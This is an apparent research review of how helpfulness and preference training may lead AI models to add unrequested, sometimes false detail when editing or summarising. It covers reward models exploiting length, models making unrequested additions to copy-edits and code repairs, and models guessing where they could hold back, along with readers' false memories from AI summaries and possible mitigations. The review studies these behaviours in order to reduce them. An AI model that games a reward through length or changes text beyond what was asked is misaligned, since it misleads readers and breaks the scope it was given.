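AI models may add statements to a text because developers train them to give answers people like, and people like answers that explain more. A model trained this way might add explanations even when someone only wants a copy-edit.

A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in stages:

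1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, often written by people.
2. In preference training, people or an LLM judge compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to write answers more like the winners.
3. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer, for example to a maths problem, and rewards the model if it is right.

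The argument is mainly about preference training. In the version that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe, developers first train a reward model to score answers. If two answers A and B have the scores R(A) and R(B), the scores should predict how often people choose A:

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here exp(R) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. If A leads by one point, people should choose A 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, they should choose it 88% of the time.

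Suppose raters compare two explanations of the blood-pressure sentence and usually pick the one that defines systolic pressure. Training the reward model on those choices will raise that explanation's score. But the data records only which explanation raters picked, not why, so the reward model may end up giving higher scores for definitions, a friendly tone or length.

Developers then adjust the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

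R(x, y) − λD

where *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, *D* measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift into strange text that happens to score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the assistant straight from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

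The argument that this process leads to false additions has four premises:

1. People and automated graders prefer longer answers that explain more.
2. Reward models learn this preference.
3. Training then makes models add detail even when a task asks for none.
4. Added detail is wrong more often than restated source.

### What people and graders prefer

People prefer longer answers, but only slightly. In data examined by Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time when raters compared answers to general questions and 59.6% of the time when Stack Exchange users voted on technical answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win.

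LLM judges seem to favour longer answers more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on 50 pairs of answers in which one was a longer version of the other, written to elaborate without adding facts. A judge scoring only quality would call a tie or favour the shorter version. Three judges favoured the longer one, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) is a collection of human preferences between long-form answers. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked a long answer where people had preferred a concise one.

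The expanded answers in *Judging the Judges* contained no new facts by design, so the result shows only that padding is rewarded, not that added facts are. In practice, though, it is hard to lengthen an answer much without adding claims. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, illustrates verbosity with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The short version mentions reduced stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, each of which a fact-checker would have to look up.

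A more serious objection is that most of these comparisons are between answers to questions, where more detail can be an improvement, and none are between edits. A rater who likes a full answer about exercise may still reject a copy-edit that adds a sentence.

### What reward models learn

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the two human data sets and on a third, in which a program generated the better and worse answers from different prompts. They then trained Llama 7B, a small early model, with each reward model. The correlation in the table measures how closely the scores of several answers to the same request are related to their lengths, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

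| Data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| Conversations (machine-made pairs) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

In the first row, a slight human preference for longer answers became a strong link between length and score, and answers more than doubled in length. Factors other than length accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already near the maximum length.

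The reward models probably exaggerated the preference for longer answers because most pairs were hard to learn from. They gave the two answers in a typical pair nearly the same score. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the shorter one had been labeled as better.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On general questions, LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost as often as after ordinary training (58%). Length alone doesn't explain this, because the answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training for length had also changed the answers in other ways, perhaps because the penalty for drifting from the original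 model kept the trained model from merely repeating itself.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, still describes response length as the stylistic feature most often exploited. But reward models don't have to score longer answers higher. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training. The same change failed on the general questions, where it left the reward model little better than guessing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that targeted corrections to reward models largely work.

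Some newer reward models favour concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models all did better when the right solution was concise, and one of them scored 81.2% with concise solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. These models might still favour length in other kinds of text, such as explanations for patients. But the results show that Singhal and colleagues' 2023 findings can't be assumed to describe current practice.

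### From longer answers to unrequested additions

Even if training makes answers longer, a model could learn to elaborate when answering questions and hold back when making light edits. The argument holds only if the habit of elaborating carries over from answering to editing.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of how such training affects accuracy, includes an example that comes close to this. When asked for the names of some famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, Llama-2 70B listed names after supervised fine-tuning. After preference training as well, it described each actor in detail. This is weak evidence about edits, because many people who ask such a question would welcome a line about each actor.

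The best evidence on edits comes from computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. The smallest correct repair undoes the damage, so the researchers could measure everything else a model changed. In one function that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 fixed the bug but deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required.

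Of 530 working code repairs with especially large changes, 64% added checks or fallbacks, and 24% added features such as plotting. Like explanatory additions in prose, these are often sensible, but nobody requested them. A request to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess change from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 0 matches the smallest repair. The share of repairs that worked rose slightly.

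Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to make repairs. In their main version, a repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned

0.1 − *e*

where *e* is the excess change. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a broken one. The trained model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a model whose reward depended only on passing the tests. It also repaired slightly more functions, 78% against 74%.

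This is good evidence that the reward affects how much a model edits, but it doesn't show that helpfulness training caused the excess. The experiments rewarded passing tests, not pleasing people, and the researchers didn't compare any leading model with its own pretrained version. The leading models also differed widely from one another. On the function that needed one changed line, the typical repair inserted from two to 60 lines, depending on the model. All of these models are assistants, so helpfulness training alone can't explain that range.

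For prose, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) compared how pretrained and further trained versions of models revised text. The models were given the exact number of words by which a text was too long or too short, and the researchers measured how much each model added or cut. The pretrained models shared a pattern of failure, which further training changed differently in each model. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when the prompt called for deletions. A general tendency to add text would have shifted all the models in the same direction. But the study counted words, not statements, and its prompts asked for a change in length, so it can't show whether a model adds new claims when an edit should add none.

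Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked for minimal edits to student essays changed more than requested, but the study did not compare the models with their pretrained versions. The argument is therefore weakest in assuming that a tendency learned from answering questions carries over to editing. No published experiment appears to follow one model through its training and count the additions it makes to prose it should leave alone.

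Developers' own rules also count against the idea that training rewards additions everywhere. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Its February 2025 version says that a model transforming a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says more generally that instructions should be interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Adding an economic claim to a student's essay during a grammar check would break OpenAI's rule and would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Both companies use these documents to guide training, so a grader who follows them should mark such an edit down, but the documents contain no data on how consistently graders do so.

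### Whether the extra detail is wrong

When the source is accurate, adding to it is almost by definition riskier than restating it. Chan and colleagues reported lower scores for explaining claims, which fits this, though part of the gap came from the evidence available. It is harder to determine how often the particular details that training encourages are wrong.

Lin and colleagues provide the most useful figures. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 example answers written by people, then used preference training, with the model's own ratings as the reward. An LLM judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the fine-tuned version 72.9% of the time. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer on three tests. The last column shows the share of the net increase in facts that was wrong.

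| Test | Correct facts, before → after | Wrong facts, before → after | Share of the increase that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 70% |
| General factual requests | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 47% |
| Knowledge-heavy requests from several sources | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 13% |

After preference training, the number of wrong facts rose on all three tests. The share of facts that were wrong rose only in the biographies, where it had been 56% before training. On the other two tests the share fell, because the added facts were right more often than the earlier ones. Whether training "lowers accuracy" therefore depends on whether one measures the number or the share. For someone who wants a source left unchanged, the number matters more, because correct additions don't cancel out false ones.

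The biographies also got worse before preference training began. The pretrained model, given a few example biographies, produced 13.5 wrong facts per biography. Fine-tuning on people's answers roughly doubled that to 26.8, a bigger rise than preference training caused. Lin and colleagues argue that human answers contain facts the model never learned, so imitating them teaches it to go beyond what it has learned. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies from a version of the model that could look things up. These biographies were more accurate than the model's own, but training on them made the model less accurate than training on its own biographies did.

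Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this idea by changing the share of facts in the training answers that the pretrained model could already recall. When it could recall all of them, Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote after training, compared with about 39% when it could recall half or none. The model trained only on facts it could recall also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, so part of its advantage came from avoiding people it could recall little about. Becker and colleagues also tested Lin and colleagues' remedy, which uses the model's answers in place of human ones for factual requests, and found that it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

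They also tested OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Its biographies became more accurate at each stage.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Supported claims in biographies | Supported claims about varied topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Preference training | 200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Training with verifiable rewards | 229 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

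This is the opposite of what happened to Llama-2 70B's biographies. OLMo had been trained to decline when it lacked the knowledge to answer, and the percentages exclude the questions it declined. On varied topics, where it seldom declined, accuracy hardly changed. After preference training, OLMo made about 630 more supported claims on those topics and about 340 more unsupported ones. So modern preference training can still produce more detail, including more false detail, even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

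Models now differ widely in how often they guess rather than hold back when they lack a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm calculates how often each model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

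These rates cover only the questions a model lacks the answer to. If a model lacks the answer to 30% of questions and guesses on 59% of those, it gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. With a guessing rate of 4%, that falls to about 1%. The rates also come from direct questions, while a model rewriting a text can always leave out a doubtful detail. Still, the differences between models suggest that a developer can make an assistant that rarely guesses, and that the fourth premise is much more worrying for some models than for others.

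### Training that makes models say less

Preference training can also reduce additions if the preferences reward accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, had GPT-4 list the errors in a model's answers and rewrite the answers until it found none. They then trained a reward model to prefer the corrected answers and used it to train two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. Both then gave more concise answers. The share of Alpaca's answers with at least one false statement fell from 65% to 55% on general questions and from 79% to 64% on educational ones, but only from 48% to 47% on science questions.

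This shows that preference training does not always add detail. It is weaker evidence against the argument that training for helpfulness encourages additions, because the researchers rewarded answers for being free of errors, not for being popular. GPT-4 both corrected the training answers and later judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid statements that GPT-4 would reject.

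Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward. An answer earned the main reward point only if every claim in it was supported, and lost up to 0.2 points for giving little information. One test required answers based on a supplied document, which is close to a rewriting task. On this test, the average number of claims in Qwen3 4B's answers fell from 8.5 to 4.2, and the share supported by the document rose from 83.6% to 93.1%.

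The model's unsupported claims fell from about 1.4 per answer to 0.3, and its supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. So about a quarter of the claims that disappeared were unsupported, compared with a sixth of the claims in the original answers. The dropped claims were somewhat less reliable than the rest, as the argument implies, but most were supported, and a patient might have wanted some of them.

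The researchers also tried to restore the detail by rewarding answers for containing as many claims as the original model's. The answers grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. This result is the most direct support for the argument in any of these studies, because the reward explicitly favored more claims. However, human raters don't literally count claims, and the prompts were questions rather than requests to edit text.

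### Other explanations for additions

Models may have learned to add things before any helpfulness training. Pretraining text includes textbooks, encyclopedias and journalism, which frequently define terms and explain why something matters. The BBC journalists in Maynez and colleagues' study often added unsupported material. A model that predicts such text well will tend to follow "systolic pressure" with a definition, whether or not a rater would reward it.

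*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also traces falsehoods to pretraining. It proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. This matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model that adds background to a text should make more mistakes about a rare drug's side effects than about systolic pressure, which textbooks define repeatedly.

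Later training could remove many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than nothing. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

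*p* − 9(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.9.

This is a convincing account of why models guess when asked a question. It is less convincing for unrequested additions, because copy-editing involves no question to answer and a model loses nothing by leaving out background information. The habit of guessing might spread from tests to edits, but this is untested, as is the spread of a habit of elaborating.

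Training on reasoning may add errors too. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models in which one version had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions had much higher hallucination rates across three tests. Such training rewards correct final answers, not responses that people like, so helpfulness can't be the cause here. In a sample of questions that only the reasoning version got wrong, most errors came from faulty steps in the reasoning.

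*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, through its training. By the end, the model gave confident wrong answers to 3.83% of 22,267 questions, 13.7 times the share for the pretrained model. Most of the increase came during fine-tuning and preference training, which is consistent with the argument about helpfulness. The share rose by a further 37% during the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. But the study counted only errors made with high confidence, and training also made the model more confident in general, so it may already have been getting some of these questions wrong with less confidence.

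### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give the same editing tasks to successive copies of one model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would both do, because their developers have published copies from each stage. The test could borrow its design from Zhu and colleagues' work on code:

1. Take accurate passages and plant a few spelling mistakes in each, so that the correct edit is known exactly.
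2. Ask every copy to fix the spelling and change nothing else. Show all of them the same few worked examples, because a pretrained model may not follow a bare instruction.
3. Have annotators who don't know which copy produced an edit mark every statement that the passage neither makes nor implies.
4. Check each addition against outside evidence and label it true, false or unverified.

Additions to such simple edits may be rare, so the test would have to be large. If 2% of edits contained an addition before preference training and 4% did afterwards, researchers would need roughly 1,100 edits from each copy to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The stage at which additions increased would point to the cause:

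| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Additions are already common in the pretrained model | Imitation of explanatory prose |
| They increase during supervised fine-tuning | Example answers that go beyond the request |
| They increase during preference training | Raters' or graders' liking for fuller answers |
| They increase only with verifiable rewards | A side effect of training on reasoning |
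| They stay level or decrease | Helpfulness training doesn't encourage additions to edits |

Each training stage uses new data as well as a new kind of reward, so if the model added more claims after preference training, researchers would need a follow-up experiment to find the cause. They could train two versions of the fine-tuned copy, one on ordinary preferences and one on preferences balanced so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. If only the first version started adding claims to spelling corrections, the preference for longer answers would be the cause.

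## What readers notice, and what reduces false additions

The usual safeguard against false additions is a person who reads the output before using it, such as an editor approving a translation or a patient deciding whether to trust a summary. Research on how people rate AI-written text, and on what they remember after reading a mistake, suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds.

### How readers rate AI-written text

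Chan and colleagues compared how 50 lay readers reacted to two kinds of plain-language summary. Each person first read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews, then questioned a chatbot about three other abstracts. A model used the person's questions to write a personalised summary of each abstract.

| Average score | Expert-written | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| How faithful the summary seemed (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 4.28 |
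| How well it explained unfamiliar concepts (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| Comprehension test | 9.03 | 9.83 |

The readers had no medical training, so their faithfulness ratings measure how faithful the summaries seemed to them. The claim scores from the same project suggest that summaries that seem faithful can still contain poorly supported explanations.

Comprehension improved, with 27 people scoring higher on the personalised summaries and 13 scoring lower. But how highly people rated the summaries had almost no correlation with how well they understood them (at most 0.08 in either direction). With only 50 people, the study could have missed a true correlation of about 0.3, but a strong one is unlikely.

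The comprehension questions covered the motivation and results of each review. They didn't test whether readers could spot an error, so someone could get full marks and still believe a false explanation.

Personalisation may not explain the higher scores, because the two settings also differed in length, writing style and who wrote the summary, and only one included a conversation. The expert summaries always came first, so practice may also have raised the later scores. An earlier crowdsourced study that Chan and colleagues cite found that people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, although they rated the two about equally. The studies disagree about which kind of summary helps more, but in both, ratings were a poor measure of understanding.

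Experts can also fail to notice that a model has changed a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning or computing three abstracts of the same research paper: the original, a rewrite of it by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers who had to guess which was which were confident in their guesses but couldn't reliably tell them apart. The rewritten abstracts got the best ratings for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. These ratings don't show that the rewrites were accurate, only that a rewrite can gain readers' trust without offering new evidence.

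Distrust of AI may not protect readers either. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it above the reviews. These participants already believed what a general warning to be sceptical of AI would have said.

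### Errors that readers remember

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether people who witness an event catch mistakes in a summary of it. Participants watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read either an accurate or a misleading summary and then took a memory test.

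SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 331 people completed both sessions and the researchers analysed 328 of them. When asked which of two signs the car had approached, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would have given about 50%. Nearly everyone (96.6%) knew whether the scene took place by day or by night, so people hadn't simply forgotten the video.

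The large gap of nearly 39 points reflects more than damage to memory. Part of it arose because the accurate summary gave its readers the right answer. Some readers who failed to correct the mistake in the misleading summary may also have remembered the right sign but trusted the text more than their memory.

The experiment tested errors in summaries generally, not explanatory additions. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers edited AI-generated summaries to name the wrong sign. This contradicted the video, so witnesses had the information needed to reject it. Someone who reads a false definition of systolic pressure usually has no memory to check it against, and may be even less likely to object.

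In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 20 summaries of the videos. Of these, 60% included material that wasn't in the video, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles, and 19 of the 20 left out the collision. The sample is tiny and the source was a video, so these rates are weak evidence about rewriting text.

Telling people that AI had written the summary didn't protect their memory, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study. Such a notice applies to the whole text and doesn't tell readers that the sign is the part to doubt.

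PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment, which found a weaker effect. People who read a misleading summary recalled only slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest conditions, and the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the event with a misleading chatbot recalled the most false memories. This suggests that conversation may be riskier than reading, which matters because many people ask for explanations in a chat.

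Active checking seems to help somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied 432 people who read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. In their conference abstract, the team says that errors in such a report distorted people's memory of the incident. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

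### Copying from the source

Since readers miss errors, developers have tried to stop models from writing them. The simplest way is to have the model reuse the source's own words. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure copying by finding every run of words that an answer shares with its source. If an answer has |*A*| words and the copied runs have lengths |*f*|, then

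coverage = (sum of |*f*|) / |*A*|

density = (sum of |*f*|²) / |*A*|

A 20-word answer with copied runs of eight and six words has a coverage of 14/20 = 0.7 and a density of (64 + 36)/20 = 5. Squaring the lengths gives more weight to long quotations than to scattered words. In an existing set of answers by six models to 839 questions, the models that copied more had fewer unsupported passages. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few models and they differed in other ways too.

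Long and colleagues then tried three ways to make models copy more:

- **Reordering:** the model picks relevant sentences from the source and only changes their order.
- **Linking:** it may also write short transitions between the copied sentences.
- **Refining:** it drafts an answer, gets feedback on copying, accuracy, relevance and fluency, and revises the draft until it scores high enough.

The next table gives results for a large model and a small one. The support score is the average score from two automatic checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore, over three sets of questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the wording, and lower perplexity usually means smoother text.

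| Method | DeepSeek-V3: support | DeepSeek-V3: perplexity | Mistral 7B: support | Mistral 7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two ordinary prompts | 74.6 | 31.3 | 77.6 | 26.8 |
| Reordering | 91.0 | 40.3 | 87.7 | 47.3 |
| Linking | 80.5 | 32.8 | 89.3 | 52.8 |
| Refining | 88.9 | 26.1 | 87.3 | 21.0 |

All three methods raised the support score. Reordering made the text rougher for both models. Refining raised the score almost as much as reordering did, and it made the text smoother.

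The support scores probably make copying look more reliable than it is, because an automatic checker will almost always find support for a sentence that appears word for word in the source. But a copied sentence can still mislead without its context, for example when an answer quotes an argument from a judgment but leaves out that the court rejected it.

Long and colleagues also used 365 examples to train models to prefer copied answers. On a test where the supplied documents contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama 3 8B gave answers that matched the documents for 92.8% of questions, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. This training should help when a model would otherwise replace an unfamiliar fact with a familiar one, but it would also make a model repeat a document's errors.

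In these tests, models answered questions from documents rather than explaining the documents. An answer copied from an abstract is little help to a patient who can't follow the abstract. Alpaca's trial summaries had a low rate of false explanations, but they had the same drawback because they were heavily copied.

### Correcting words as the model writes them

Another method allows new wording but checks it during writing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, combine a language model with an entailment model, which scores how well the source supports the text so far. For each new token, the system does the following:

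1. The language model proposes a token.
2. The entailment model scores the text with that token, using the part of the source that the language model is drawing on.
3. The system estimates which other tokens would raise the score and gives them higher probabilities.
4. It mixes these probabilities with the language model's own, picks a token, and repeats the process until the choice stops improving.

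The mixture depends on a setting α between 0 and 1:

new probability = (1 − α) × language model's probability + α × probability based on support

Suppose the language model has written "the drug reduces" and gives "strokes" a probability of 0.5 and "pressure" 0.3. If the support-based probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, an α of 0.5 gives "strokes" 0.3 and "pressure" 0.5, so the more faithful word becomes more likely. An α of 0 would leave the language model's probabilities unchanged.

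Yu and colleagues report that LORE produces 5.8% better summaries. An LLM judge compared machine summaries of articles on speech and language disorders with summaries by the articles' authors. It preferred the machine summary in 67.1% of cases without LORE and 71.0% with it, a gain of 3.9 percentage points, or 5.8% of the original figure. The judge scored overall quality, so this result does not show that false additions fell by 5.8%. The language models were small, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

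LORE's main drawback was that its summaries sometimes repeated accurate information, because it replaces one token at a time and can't delete a sentence. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot generally don't have.

LORE inherits the entailment model's weakness with explanations, so it would steer the language model away from a correct definition of systolic pressure as well as a false one.

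### A second pass against the source

A model can also revise its finished draft against the source, which works with any chatbot because it needs only another prompt. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Llama 3.3 70B received a simplified text and its source, with instructions to correct fabricated content, contradictions and overgeneralisations, and to return the text unchanged if it had none of these errors.

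The revised texts kept more of the original wording. For one system, BLEU, a score based on short runs of shared words, rose from 7.63 to 15.00. But for another system, SARI, which measures how well a simplification keeps, deletes and adds words, fell from 42.98 to 33.41, so the second pass undid some of the simplification. Neither score measures false statements, so the size of the gain in accuracy is unknown.

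Yu and colleagues compared LORE with a second pass in which GPT-4 rewrote its own summaries. The second pass improved a larger share of summaries, but LORE did better on faithfulness. A second pass can fix problems that a token-by-token method can't, such as repetition, but it also gives the model another chance to add false statements. The checklist made LLM judges stricter, so more specific instructions might also limit these additions.

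### Finding evidence before explaining

The methods above keep the output close to the source, but an explanation also needs information from elsewhere. A system can search for that evidence first and write the explanation from what it finds. To explain the blood-pressure trial, it would retrieve a textbook passage on systolic pressure, base the definition on that passage and cite it.

Some indirect evidence supports this approach. NotebookLM, which retrieves passages, gave fewer flawed answers than ChatGPT or Gemini, though the difference may be due to chance. Retrieved explanations also reduced errors of certainty in health summaries for patients. Neither result shows how many false explanations retrieval prevents. Chan and colleagues also tested a method they call retrieval, but it looked up readers' earlier questions and profiles instead of medical evidence.

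Retrieval adds a search step, which can return irrelevant passages. The model may then write from memory and cite those passages anyway, much like the AI-written Wikipedia articles with real but off-topic references.

Copying and retrieval could work together. If the system adds a retrieved textbook passage to the source, a method that blocks unsupported statements will allow a definition based on that passage. PlainQAFact already adds retrieved passages to the source when it checks explanations.

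### Showing readers what is new

Tracked changes and labels leave additions in the text but make them visible. None of the studies discussed so far measured whether they help readers catch errors, so they are still only proposals for dealing with false additions.

Tracked changes work well for light edits. Many word processors can compare the original with the new version and mark every insertion and deletion. The comparison doesn't depend on understanding the text, so it marks plausible additions too. It would have marked the claim about production costs that Claude Haiku added to a student's essay, for example, and it would also mark a deletion that strengthens a claim, such as the loss of "may".

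The writer still has to read the marked changes. If a model corrects 40 commas and adds one claim, the claim is easy to miss, so it might help to show punctuation changes separately from new words. When a model rewrites the text thoroughly, nearly everything is marked and the marks no longer help.

For explanations, a system could label each sentence by its origin:

> From the trial: The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo.
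>
> Added background: Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts.

A patient could then see that the trial's authors didn't write the second sentence, and could ask a doctor about it or look it up. The label doesn't show whether the background is true.

The labels are hard to assign correctly. Asking the model where each sentence came from is risky, because its account can change even when the document and the answer stay the same, as in the test about France's capital. An entailment model may do better, because a label of origin only has to show whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. It would still make mistakes, especially with heavy paraphrase, and a false addition labelled "from the trial" would be worse than one with no label.

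A related proposal, *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), is for people who use AI to write stories that depend on background research. It notes that people who work with information tend to rely too much on AI output, even when it is wrong. Labels could make this worse if readers took a missing warning as proof that a sentence was true.

### The cost of forbidding additions

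A rule against additions suits a copy-edit, but in an explanation it excludes the extra information the reader asked for. The largest gain in Chan and colleagues' ratings was for how well the personalised summaries explained unfamiliar concepts.

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations for patients and 95 are true. Forbidding it to add explanations would prevent the five false ones but also lose the 95 true ones. Suppose instead that an editor deletes whatever an automatic check flags, and the check catches 80% of the false explanations and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. The editor would then delete four false explanations and nine or ten true ones, leaving one false explanation and about 85 true ones.

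Which result is better depends on the harm a mistake could do. One wrong instruction for taking a drug could outweigh dozens of good definitions, so a leaflet on dosage might reasonably stick to wording that a pharmacist has approved. A vague definition of an artery in a news story for schoolchildren does much less harm, and some of them couldn't follow the story without it.
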